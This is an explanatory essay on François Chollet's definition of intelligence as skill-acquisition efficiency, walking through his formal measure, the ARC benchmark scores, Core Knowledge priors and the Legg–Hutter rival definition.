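# Intelligence as Skill-Acquisition Efficiency: Chollet's Definition, the ARC Benchmarks and the Dispute over Scaling

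## What is the dispute about?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a family of tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first in 2019, along with the definition of intelligence he wanted it to measure: how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Each puzzle in the first test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People do this well without training. For about five years large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, did it very badly, and Chollet took their failure as evidence that making such models larger would not produce general intelligence. The best models now pass the original test and both of its successors, which the non-profit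 ARC Prize Foundation maintains. People disagree about how much of his argument still holds.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from chess. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of computer science, wrote that human players need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need the same general abilities to play at the top level. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves and replies, and it could do nothing else. Neither the program nor what its builders had learned from making it carried over to anything except similar board games.

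The assumption seemed safe, Chollet argues, because we judge machines as we judge each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill through some general capacity to learn, and we can infer the capacity from the skill. We can't make the same inference about a machine, because its makers may have supplied the skill another way. In Chollet's phrase, they can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or practice data. Deep Blue relied on built-in knowledge, as does a chatbot whose author has typed in a reply to every query he could think of. Chollet's limiting case for practice data is a lookup table that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good move, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations than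 it was when it was small.

Real systems of the time resembled the table more than their publicity suggested. OpenAI trained Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

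From such cases Chollet distinguishes skill, which is competence at a particular task, from ability, which lets a system become competent at many tasks, including some for which nobody prepared it. Psychologists make a similar distinction, which goes back to Raymond Cattell, between crystallised intelligence and fluid intelligence. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge and practised competence, such as reading, while fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. Both notions also have a long history in AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky wanted machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them, whereas John McCarthy, as paraphrased, wanted them to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet sides with McCarthy and reserves the word intelligence for the fluid kind.

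People who argue this way have long been accused of moving the goalposts. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet replies that the accusers confuse the product of intelligence with the process that made it. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the programmers, and the program records its result, much as paper records a proof. No single task can therefore demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. ARC, a set of many small puzzles that each have their own rule, is his attempt to create such a task. His reply is coherent, but the same reasoning could apply to ARC. If developers can find a way to prepare a system for the whole family of puzzles, a high score is no better evidence of intelligence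 than a win at chess.

### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet informally defines generalisation as handling situations that differ from those already encountered. He distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a few hundred photographs and writes fixed rules for sorting them. Every photograph is new to the program, which has learned nothing from any of them, but the engineer has put knowledge of them into the rules. Chollet therefore holds that a test of intelligence needs situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

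Intelligence tests written for people do not measure the intelligence of machines. They depend on test-takers not having practised for them, but a programmer who has read the test can write a program to solve its tasks. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that solved geometric analogies like those in such tests. Evans had worked out a general method for solving them and encoded it in the program, so on Chollet's account the program's success showed Evans's intelligence rather than its own. Testers therefore have to hide the tasks from a machine's developers as well as from the machine, which is why the ARC organisers keep some of their puzzles secret.

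Chollet also grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples of a known kind, as when a classifier trained on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs sorts a picture it has not seen. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole field of activity, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself under any conditions and a robot that can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he could name no example of it outside biology.

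Chollet uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation over the range of tasks that humans deal with. He does not think a more universal goal is sensible, because human minds are specialised too. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but very bad at finding the longest one.

Chollet placed the deep learning of 2019 (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) at the local level, alongside the lookup table. He allowed that later methods derived from it might reach a higher level. But he said in advance that researchers would have to show this by measuring how much prior knowledge and data the system had needed, not just by reporting a high score at some game. Much of the present disagreement is about whether anyone has met that condition.

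### Language models and scaling

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It writes a sentence by producing one word, adding it to the text and computing again. Pretraining sets the weights. A training program feeds the network an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model learns a great deal about grammar and geography without being taught either directly, because both help with prediction.

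Scaling means training models with more weights on more text, using more computation. Larger models did better at a wide variety of tasks, and many people came to believe that scaling further would lead to general intelligence. In Chollet's account of that belief, as summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, falling computing costs drove the breakthroughs of the 2010s, and the focus on size then blurred the line between memorised skill and intelligence.

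Pretraining gives a language model more practice data than any chess program ever had, and that data probably includes something close to the answer to most exam questions. When a larger model does better on an exam, it may have become more intelligent, or it may only have gained skill from more training, and we can't tell which from the score. ARC was meant to separate the two. Its puzzles use no language and require only a few elementary notions about the world, such as what an object is, so training on internet text should help very little.

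Reasoning models complicated the dispute from late 2024. Developers make them by training a pretrained language model further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The resulting model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The computation used for answering, rather than training, is called test-time compute. Developers can increase it by letting the model work for longer, or by having it try the same problem many times and choosing among the results. Testers ran OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, on the first ARC test once with 6 attempts at each puzzle and once with 1,024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the run with more attempts used about 172 times as much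 computation and solved more puzzles.

The term "scaling" has become ambiguous. It used to mean larger pretraining runs, but it can now also mean more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer. People who agree on every score may therefore still disagree about whether scaling produced those scores.

### Who runs the tests

Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for deep learning, the technology he criticises. His partner in the ARC Prize, Mike Knoop, co-founded Zapier, a company whose software connects other firms' applications. In a mid-2024 interview by Sequoia Capital, *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop recalled giving up an executive post in 2022, partly to find out whether the field was on course for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He saw models approaching human performance at a growing pace on most tests, while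 progress on ARC was slowing. In June 2024 he and Chollet announced a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes. The target score was 85%, and winners had to publish their methods. The ARC Prize became a non-profit foundation in 2025, with Greg Kamradt as president and both founders on the board.

The foundation is also a party to the dispute. In describing its mission, ARC Prize says it believes that true AGI "requires more than just scaling up existing AI models". It also receives money from the other side. Five AI laboratories sponsored the development of the third test, and ARC Prize announced an academic panel to audit its scoring at the same time. These ties are a reason to read the foundation's commentary with some care, but a weaker reason to doubt its figures, several of which have contradicted its own forecasts. Before the third test launched, for example, the organisers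 guessed that machines would still need many more moves than people, even in games they could finish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

AGI has rival definitions. A popular one, which Knoop traces to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, is a system that can do most economically useful work. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Knoop said in 2024 that existing designs might already be close to meeting the first definition, which he thought revealed more about work than about intelligence. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other, so "scaling will not produce AGI" means something different under each.

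### The scores and the question they raise

On the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% in a longer run. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, the top score for that version in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. When it appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with supporting software suited to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, describes as giving the like-for-like comparison between providers.

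While scores on ARC were low, Chollet and Knoop relied heavily on them as evidence. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved only 20% of the test puzzles, and the foundation's history of the project calls this the first strong evidence that the ideas in the 2019 paper were on the right track. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Knoop went further and called ARC's endurance probably the strongest empirical support for Chollet's definition. If the low scores supported the definition, the later high scores must weaken that support at least somewhat.

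It is much less clear what the o3 result shows, because the models that passed differ from those that failed in more than size. Writing for ARC Prize on the day of the result, Chollet said it supported his view. He argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to such a score, so a new idea must have made the difference. A supporter of scaling can answer that o3 is still a language model, and that OpenAI reached the score by using more computation both to train the model and to run it. A sceptic of both views can point out that OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which looks like the kind of practice that Chollet had warned can produce skill without intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation says that even a perfect score on the third test would not prove that a model is AGI. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing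 what the test measures, which depends on what Chollet meant by efficiency.

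## How does Chollet define intelligence?

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns information into skill at tasks that demand something new. Some of that information is knowledge the system has before it meets the task (its priors), and the rest comes from practice (its experience). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

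Chollet wanted a definition precise enough for engineers to aim at, and he does not present his as the only correct one. In a 1986 survey, two dozen prominent psychologists each gave a somewhat different definition of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet could accept both points, since he says his definition leaves out some facets of intelligence.

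To turn the definition into a formula, he first has to say what counts as a task, a learner and practice.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's model, a task has four parts. In a simple video game, for example, the player might move a figure one step at a time through a room full of obstacles towards an exit. The task state records where everything is. A generating function uses the state to produce a situation, in this case the picture on the screen. A scoring function gives the player's response a number and returns some feedback, which may reveal the score fully, partly or not at all. Finally, an update function changes the state, so that the figure moves. Chess and sorting photographs fit the same description.

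The learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, has a memory, a procedure for updating it, and a procedure for generating skill programs. A skill program plays the game by taking in a situation and returning a response. If the intelligent system is a method for training neural networks, the skill program is the trained network that plays this one game.

This formalises the distinction between ability and skill by making skill a property of the skill program and intelligence a property of the system that generated it. Chollet hoped the separation would interest researchers in program synthesis, where a computer solves a task by searching for a program that reproduces the task's examples. A program synthesiser fits his definition of an intelligent system because its output is a skill program that anyone can inspect and run without the synthesiser.

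### Training and evaluation

Training runs in a loop. The game generates a situation. Without having seen it, the system generates a skill program, which then responds to the situation. The scoring function returns a score and feedback, the system updates its memory, and the game updates its state. The loop then repeats with a new skill program. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. The curriculum depends on the learner as well as the game, because players who explore different parts of the game learn different things. When training ends, the system generates a final skill program.

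Evaluation restarts the game in rooms that may differ a good deal from the training rooms. Only the last skill program plays. It may keep a working memory from one screen to the next, but the system that generated it can no longer revise it. The program's skill is its average total score over all the evaluations the game could produce.

The split between the two phases is a way to measure what a system has learned by a given moment. Chollet warns readers not to picture a child taking a school test. A child keeps thinking and adapting during the test, so Chollet's model would treat it as more training, with blank feedback.

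Someone also has to make some choices before the formula can yield a number. One is the skill threshold, θ (theta), the level of skill that counts as solving the task. In our game, it might be reaching the exit in nine rooms out of ten. Another is the task value, ω (omega), which is how much we care about solving that task compared with others. Chollet calls both subjective. A system's scope is then every task that has some value and that the system could learn to solve, given a suitable curriculum.

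For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge and carries nothing over from earlier tasks. For a language model, that built-in knowledge includes everything pretraining has put into its weights, so any of it that is relevant to the task counts as prior knowledge, even though the model had to learn it. Chollet notes that the framework could be extended to systems that keep learning throughout their lifetimes.

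### Measuring information by the length of programs

To add and divide amounts of knowledge, practice and novelty, we need to measure them in a common unit. Chollet takes this unit from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s.

A computer stores pictures, memories and programs as strings of binary digits, or bits. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. Switching from one programming language to another changes H(s) by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string,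 because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. No general method can compute H(s) exactly, so anyone applying the theory has to approximate it.

Relative complexity, written H(s₁|s₂), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s₁ when given s₂ as input. If s₂ is a program that plays the exit game and s₁ is one that plays the same game with the colours changed, a few bits of editing instructions are enough. If s₂ plays chess instead, nearly all of s₁ must be written from scratch. Dividing H(s₁|s₂) by H(s₁) gives the share of s₁ that is still missing once we have s₂, and Chollet builds his measures of difficulty, priors and experience from shares of this kind.

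### Generalisation difficulty

Suppose the exit is on the right-hand side of every training room. The shortest program that plays these rooms perfectly is roughly "go right, stepping around obstacles". In the evaluation rooms the exit can be anywhere, so a program has to locate it on the screen and plan a route. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the second program that we would still have to write if we already had the first.

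In Chollet's notation, T is the task and C the curriculum. *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches the threshold θ in evaluation, and *TrainSol* is the shortest program that gets the best possible score in training:

$$GD_{T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{H(Sol_T^{\theta} \mid TrainSol_{T,C}^{opt})}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}$$

If the exit were always on the right in evaluation too, one program would serve for both phases and the difficulty would be 0, whereas it would be 1 if the training program were no help. Chollet describes the difficulty in words as the fraction that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction it does not explain, and the rest of his discussion fits the formula.

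This first version ignores what the system knew beforehand. Suppose a developer has built in a routine for locating exits. The evaluation rooms differ from the training rooms as much as they did before, but they no longer demand anything that the developer had not foreseen. Chollet therefore supplies the initial system, written IS with the subscript t=0, as additional free help:

$$GD_{IS,T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{H(Sol_T^{\theta} \mid TrainSol_{T,C}^{opt},\, IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}$$

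He calls this developer-aware generalisation difficulty, and this is the version he uses in his measure of intelligence. It depends on the system as well as the task, so two systems given the same lessons in the same game can face different levels of difficulty.

### The apparent clash with Occam's razor

Chollet measures difficulty from a baseline, the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and an intelligent system has to produce something better. This may seem odd, because people who follow Occam's razor expect the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence to hold up best on new cases.

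His reason is that the shortest program keeps only what the training situations require and drops information that might be useful later. He illustrates this with labelled points on a number line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label False and the point 0.15 has the label True. One of the shortest rules that fit both is "True if the number is greater than zero", but this rule gives the wrong label for a new point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores the training points and gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet draws a parallel with education. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behaviour for getting as many sweets as possible would be badly prepared for later life, which is why children also play games and learn facts of no immediate use.

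The number-line example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that more complicated rules usually do better. If the label of −0.1 had been False, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

But the definition doesn't need that stronger claim. If the simplest program that was perfect in training is still good enough in evaluation, then the task required no adaptation, and success at it doesn't measure the ability to adapt. A learner can still use Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses, because generalisation difficulty is only an examiner's measure of how much a task demanded.

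Chollet did not expect that picking the simplest program that fits a puzzle's examples would work well on ARC. CompressARC, a later solver that looks for short descriptions of each puzzle, solved roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026). Favoring simplicity can therefore solve some of these puzzles, though this result is far below the ARC Prize's 85% target.

### Priors and experience

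Chollet defines priors as the share of the solution that the initial system already explains:

$$P_{IS,T}^{\theta} = \frac{H(Sol_T^{\theta}) - H(Sol_T^{\theta} \mid IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}$$

The numerator is the number of bits we save by being able to refer to the initial system when we write the solution. A built-in routine for locating exits would save many bits in our game. Knowledge of French history would save none, so the measure barely penalizes a large model for containing it. The measure counts what an ideal reader could extract from the initial system, whether or not the system can use it.

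Experience is harder to define, because the same lesson can be news to one learner and old hat to another. Chollet measures it one step at a time:

$$E_{IS,T,t}^{\theta} = H(Sol_T^{\theta} \mid IS_t) - H(Sol_T^{\theta} \mid IS_t,\, data_t)$$

Here IS with the subscript t is the system as it stands at step t, and the data are the situation, response and feedback of that step. The first term is the number of bits of the solution that the system still lacks. The second is the number that would still be lacking if we also had the new data. The difference is what a perfect learner in the same position could have gained from the step. Chollet then adds up all the steps and divides by the complexity of the solution, which puts experience on the same scale as priors:

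$$E_{IS,T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{\sum_t E_{IS,T,t}^{\theta}}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}$$

Experience therefore measures the relevant new information a system receives, rather than its practice time. Decorations on the walls of a room add nothing, because they have no bearing on the solution. A lesson the system has already absorbed also adds nothing, but one it failed to absorb counts again when repeated. Suppose the solution is 100 bits long and one lesson contains 10 bits of it. A system that absorbs the lesson at once has 0.1 of experience from it, while one that retains nothing until the fourth showing has 0.4. Chollet's own example is a fixed course of 100 steps in which a fast learner absorbs enough after 10. The remaining 90 do not count against the fast learner, while all 100 count against a slow learner who needs them. OpenAI Five's long training on Dota 2 would likewise be measured by the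 relevant new information it gave the system at each step.

### The full formula

Chollet can now write down the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks. Since every term refers to the task's own threshold, we can leave out the superscripts:

$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

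The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The fraction divides the generalisation difficulty that the system overcame by the relevant information it had from priors and experience combined. The P with the subscript C is the probability that the system goes through curriculum C, and is unrelated to priors. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold. If the system sometimes fails to learn the task, the probabilities in the sum add up to less than one, which lowers its score. Chollet then multiplies the sum by the threshold and by the value of the task, and averages the results over the scope.

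He gives a second version that replaces the threshold with the best skill the system could ever reach on each task. He considers the first version more useful, because people who apply AI usually want adequate performance at low cost. The first version is also better for comparisons, because we can't sensibly compare how efficiently two systems learned if one ended up far more skilled.

The formula does not include computation. Two systems that reached the threshold with the same information would get the same score, even if one tried ten candidate programs for each lesson and the other tried ten million. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add, and says he concentrated on information because he thought it the most useful for research at the time. Reasoning models use a great deal of test-time compute, but anyone who argues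 that such a model is unintelligent because it is expensive to run needs a premise that the 2019 formula does not contain. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third test, still treats intelligence as efficiency but uses the number of actions a player takes as a single proxy for data, time, computation and risk.

### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose systems A and B both learn the exit game to the same threshold, and the shortest solution is 100 bits long. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the value and the threshold both to 1, and assume each system is certain to follow one particular curriculum. The other numbers are invented.

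| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Experience | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Priors plus experience | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors plus experience) | 0.43 | 0.11 |

B's developers built in knowledge worth 70 of the 100 bits, and practice offered it another 20. Given B's initial system and the shortest training program, we would need only 10 more bits to write the solution. A started with 20 bits and got 50 from practice, so we would need 30 more.

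A and B would tie on an ordinary leaderboard, but here A's score is almost four times as high. This is partly because A had less information to work with, but mostly because the task was harder for it. If A had needed as much information as B, its score would still have been 0.33. B's built-in knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by increasing the priors in the denominator and reducing the difficulty in the numerator. Even if A reached the threshold in only half of its possible training runs, its score would drop only to 0.21, nearly twice B's.

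The priors, experience and difficulty in each column add up to 1, but the definitions don't require this. A very slow learner's experience alone can exceed 1.

By the same arithmetic, a system's mark is 0 if its developer supplies the skill through priors or training data. If the initial system already contains the whole solution, as a chess program does, its priors are 1 and its difficulty is 0. A developer can also train the system on so many rooms that they cover anything the evaluation could include. The shortest program that is perfect in training is then also good enough in evaluation, so the difficulty is again 0.

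A score of 0 may mean that the system did not adapt, or that the task did not require it to. In the second case, even a brilliant learner would get 0. Chollet therefore wants test designers to state how much generalisation their tasks require, and to discard tests that require none.

### Why the scope is human

The formula averages over a scope of tasks, so its result depends on which tasks we include and how much we value them. A system that could learn only exit games might do very well if the scope contained only exit games. Chollet therefore compares two systems only on tasks that both can learn, and only at a skill level that both can reach. This doesn't settle which tasks to choose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a rival definition, wanted a single absolute scale for all intelligence. Chollet thinks a measure has to start from a particular range of tasks, and that ours should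 start from the tasks people deal with.

Chollet begins with the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well if we average their results over every possible problem. A method can do better than chance on some problems only by making assumptions that suit them. Chollet does not claim that this settles whether human intelligence is universal. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, but those that arise in our universe are a special selection, and a mind could in principle suit all of them.

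He argues that the human mind is not like that by comparing it with the human body. People who do well in one physical test tend to do well in others, so statisticians could calculate a general factor of fitness, much as psychologists calculate a general factor of intelligence from the correlations between mental tests. The body is also versatile, since it evolved on the East African savanna but can climb Everest and play basketball. But nobody would conclude that a fit person can handle every physical environment, including the surface of Venus.

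The mind likewise copes with piano-playing and linear algebra, which had no part in its evolution, but it has clear limits. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or to plan more than a few years ahead. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically unable to do it in four. Intelligence tests don't reveal such limits, because test designers include only tasks that people can do.

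These facts are good evidence that human intelligence is specialised, but they don't show that we should measure machines against it. Chollet's argument for doing so is more practical. We are bad at recognising intelligence in anything unlike ourselves, including octopuses, markets and evolution, even when they fit the usual definitions. Human tasks are the only range we can currently recognise, value and assess. He presents the choice of a human standard as a reflection of our own position. He also sees no reason to think human efficiency is the maximum, and says a machine could surpass people either by learning more efficiently within the same scope or by having a broader one.

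### Which prior knowledge to control for

The formula can in principle compare systems with very different priors, because it adds priors and experience on a single scale. But nobody can measure all the relevant knowledge in a brain or a large neural network, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing every prior that a test assumes. Comparing a system with people therefore requires working out what knowledge people are born with.

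Chollet sorts innate human priors into three kinds. Sensorimotor priors include reflexes such as an infant's grasp, and they matter only to someone who wants to build an artificial body. Meta-learning priors guide how we learn, for example by leading us to expect that events have causes and that things change continuously. Chollet says a test should not control for these, because they are the intelligence it is meant to measure. Knowledge priors concern the world itself, such as what an object is, and these are the ones to control for. He admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. The brain's navigation system, for example, could be a way of learning about space or knowledge about it.

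A fair test would then rely only on innate human knowledge. Adults bring decades of learning to any test, so its designer has to choose tasks on which that learning gives no advantage. This rules out language, learned symbols such as arrows, acquired concepts such as "cat", and games like chess that some people have practised.

Chollet also says that a system with less knowledge than the test assumes is at a disadvantage, and that researchers should not use the test on a system with more. Read strictly, the second rule might exclude every large language model, since pretraining supplies far more knowledge than an infant has. But his formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so whether the test measures a language model fairly depends on how much its training has taught it about tasks of that kind.

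### Core Knowledge

Chollet draws his list of innate human knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, review evidence for four systems, which represent objects, agents, number and space. They look for each system in human infants, other animals and adults from very different cultures, and identify it by its characteristic limits. They reject both the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and the idea that it is a collection of hundreds of special-purpose devices.

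The evidence is fullest for objects. Infants expect an object to hold together as it moves, to follow a continuous path, and to affect other objects only by touching them. Researchers can test these expectations because infants look longer at things that seem new to them. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes an experiment in which four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. If the rod had stayed still, the infants looked at both for equally long, so they had formed no view of what was behind the block. If its visible ends had moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the two pieces, which showed that they had taken the rod for a single object.

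Newborns and newly hatched chicks show some of the same abilities, so those are unlikely to be learned. The system can also be recognized by how few objects it can track at once, about three in infants and three or four in adults. The limit is the same for adults among the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language reportedly has no number words beyond two.

The other three systems deal with agents, number and space. Infants expect agents, but not inanimate things, to pursue goals and to take efficient routes to them. The number system estimates quantities of things seen or heard, and how well it tells two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Spelke and Kinzler report that six-month-olds can distinguish quantities that differ by a factor of two, such as 8 and 16, while adults can distinguish those that differ by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. The spatial system registers the shape of the surroundings.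 Young children who are disoriented in a room use its shape to reorient themselves, and under some conditions they fail to use even an obvious cue such as a coloured wall.

Chollet adopts all four systems with small changes. He adds elementary physics to objects, and notions such as inside and outside to geometry. He describes the number system as covering small numbers, which people can add, subtract, compare and sort. Spelke and Kinzler's number system also handles large quantities, but only approximately, and they treat counting as a skill that it helps children master later. A puzzle that required an exact count of seven objects would therefore draw on something people learn. The discrepancy is minor, since nearly every adult test-taker can count to ten, but it means that the knowledge Chollet assumes is not purely innate.

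Chollet regarded the list as provisional. He wrote that psychologists had not yet established exactly what is innate, and that a test should change as they learned more. But he had reason to expect the list to stay short, because natural selection adds information to the genome very slowly, and only information about features of the world that remain stable for a very long time. People therefore cannot be born with vast amounts of knowledge peculiar to their species.

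The theory has grown slightly since. In 2007 Spelke and Kinzler already suspected a fifth system, for recognising potential social partners. They cited an experiment in which six-month-olds tended to look longer at a woman who had spoken to them in their native language than at one who had spoken a foreign language. Spelke now counts at least six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The test-makers have also changed their list. *ARC-AGI-3* names objects, agents, basic geometry and topology, and basic physics as the knowledge its games assume, but no longer includes number.

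## Is it a good definition?

Chollet offers his definition as a research tool, so critics need to show that it works badly or that another definition works better. Showing that people also use the word "intelligence" in other ways is not enough. Several of the critics' complaints also apply to the rival definitions.

### A formula that nobody can calculate

No general method can compute algorithmic complexity, and nobody has calculated the formula's value for a real system. A critic can fairly question how useful the formula is as a measure.

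Legg and Hutter faced the same question in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), because their definition also relies on algorithmic complexity. They distinguish a definition from a test, using randomness as an analogy. A random sequence has no regularities. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people check for many particular ones. But if we defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the ideal definition and improve the tests.

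Chollet can use the same defence, but a test score is then evidence of intelligence in his sense only if high scores go with high values of the formula, and nobody can check that directly. In 2019 he proposed an indirect check. Researchers would estimate the generalisation difficulty of each ARC puzzle from how well a large number of people did on it, and compare the estimates with an approximation of his formal measure. He said a strong correlation would count in favour of the formal measure and the lack of one against it.

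Others have found ways to make such measures computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) does this for the Legg–Hutter definition. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had earlier designed the C-Test, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. He replaced algorithmic complexity with a computable variant, devised by Leonid Levin, that takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences have higher values. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test.

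*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) instead uses a family of tasks built from combinations of rules. The experimenters set the difficulty by choosing how many rules to hold out, and which ones, so they can measure generalisation within the family. According to the paper, however, most of the levels test only local generalisation in Chollet's sense, and the hardest is a small step towards broad generalisation.

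Designers who generate tasks from a rule can calculate how difficult the tasks are, but developers can then prepare for the rule. Chollet criticised the C-Test for this reason, because a developer who reconstructed the program behind the questions could solve all of them. To avoid the problem, Chollet made most of the ARC puzzles by hand, so their difficulty can't be calculated that way.

A more modest reply is to keep Chollet's ratio and change the units. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the definition as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required, and notes that researchers could quantify these in various ways. Chollet suggested training a system on one video game and measuring how much practice it needs to reach a fixed level at unfamiliar variants. For example, a program that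 had learned Dota 2 with 16 characters could be tested on new ones, which a strong human player can handle at the first attempt. Hours of practice are a crude substitute for bits of relevant information, but they are easy to measure.

### Choosing and weighing the tasks

The formula averages a system's results over a set of tasks, each multiplied by the value we place on it. Chollet calls the value of one set of tasks over another "entirely subjective", and the choice of values can decide which system scores higher. Suppose one system has an efficiency of 0.6 on spatial puzzles and 0.2 on learning languages, while another has 0.3 and 0.5. If we value the puzzles at 2 and the languages at 1, the first system scores 0.7 and the second 0.55. If we swap the values, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.65.

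Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this choice by including every task that a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts in an environment, which sends back observations and rewards, and the total reward can never exceed 1. Its universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

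Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments that keep to the limit on rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but it does badly on this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the program fails in very simple ones.

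Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor. They argue that an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations, so a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents that do. This weighting also answers the objection that the No Free Lunch theorem rules out universal intelligence, since the theorem assumes all problems count equally.

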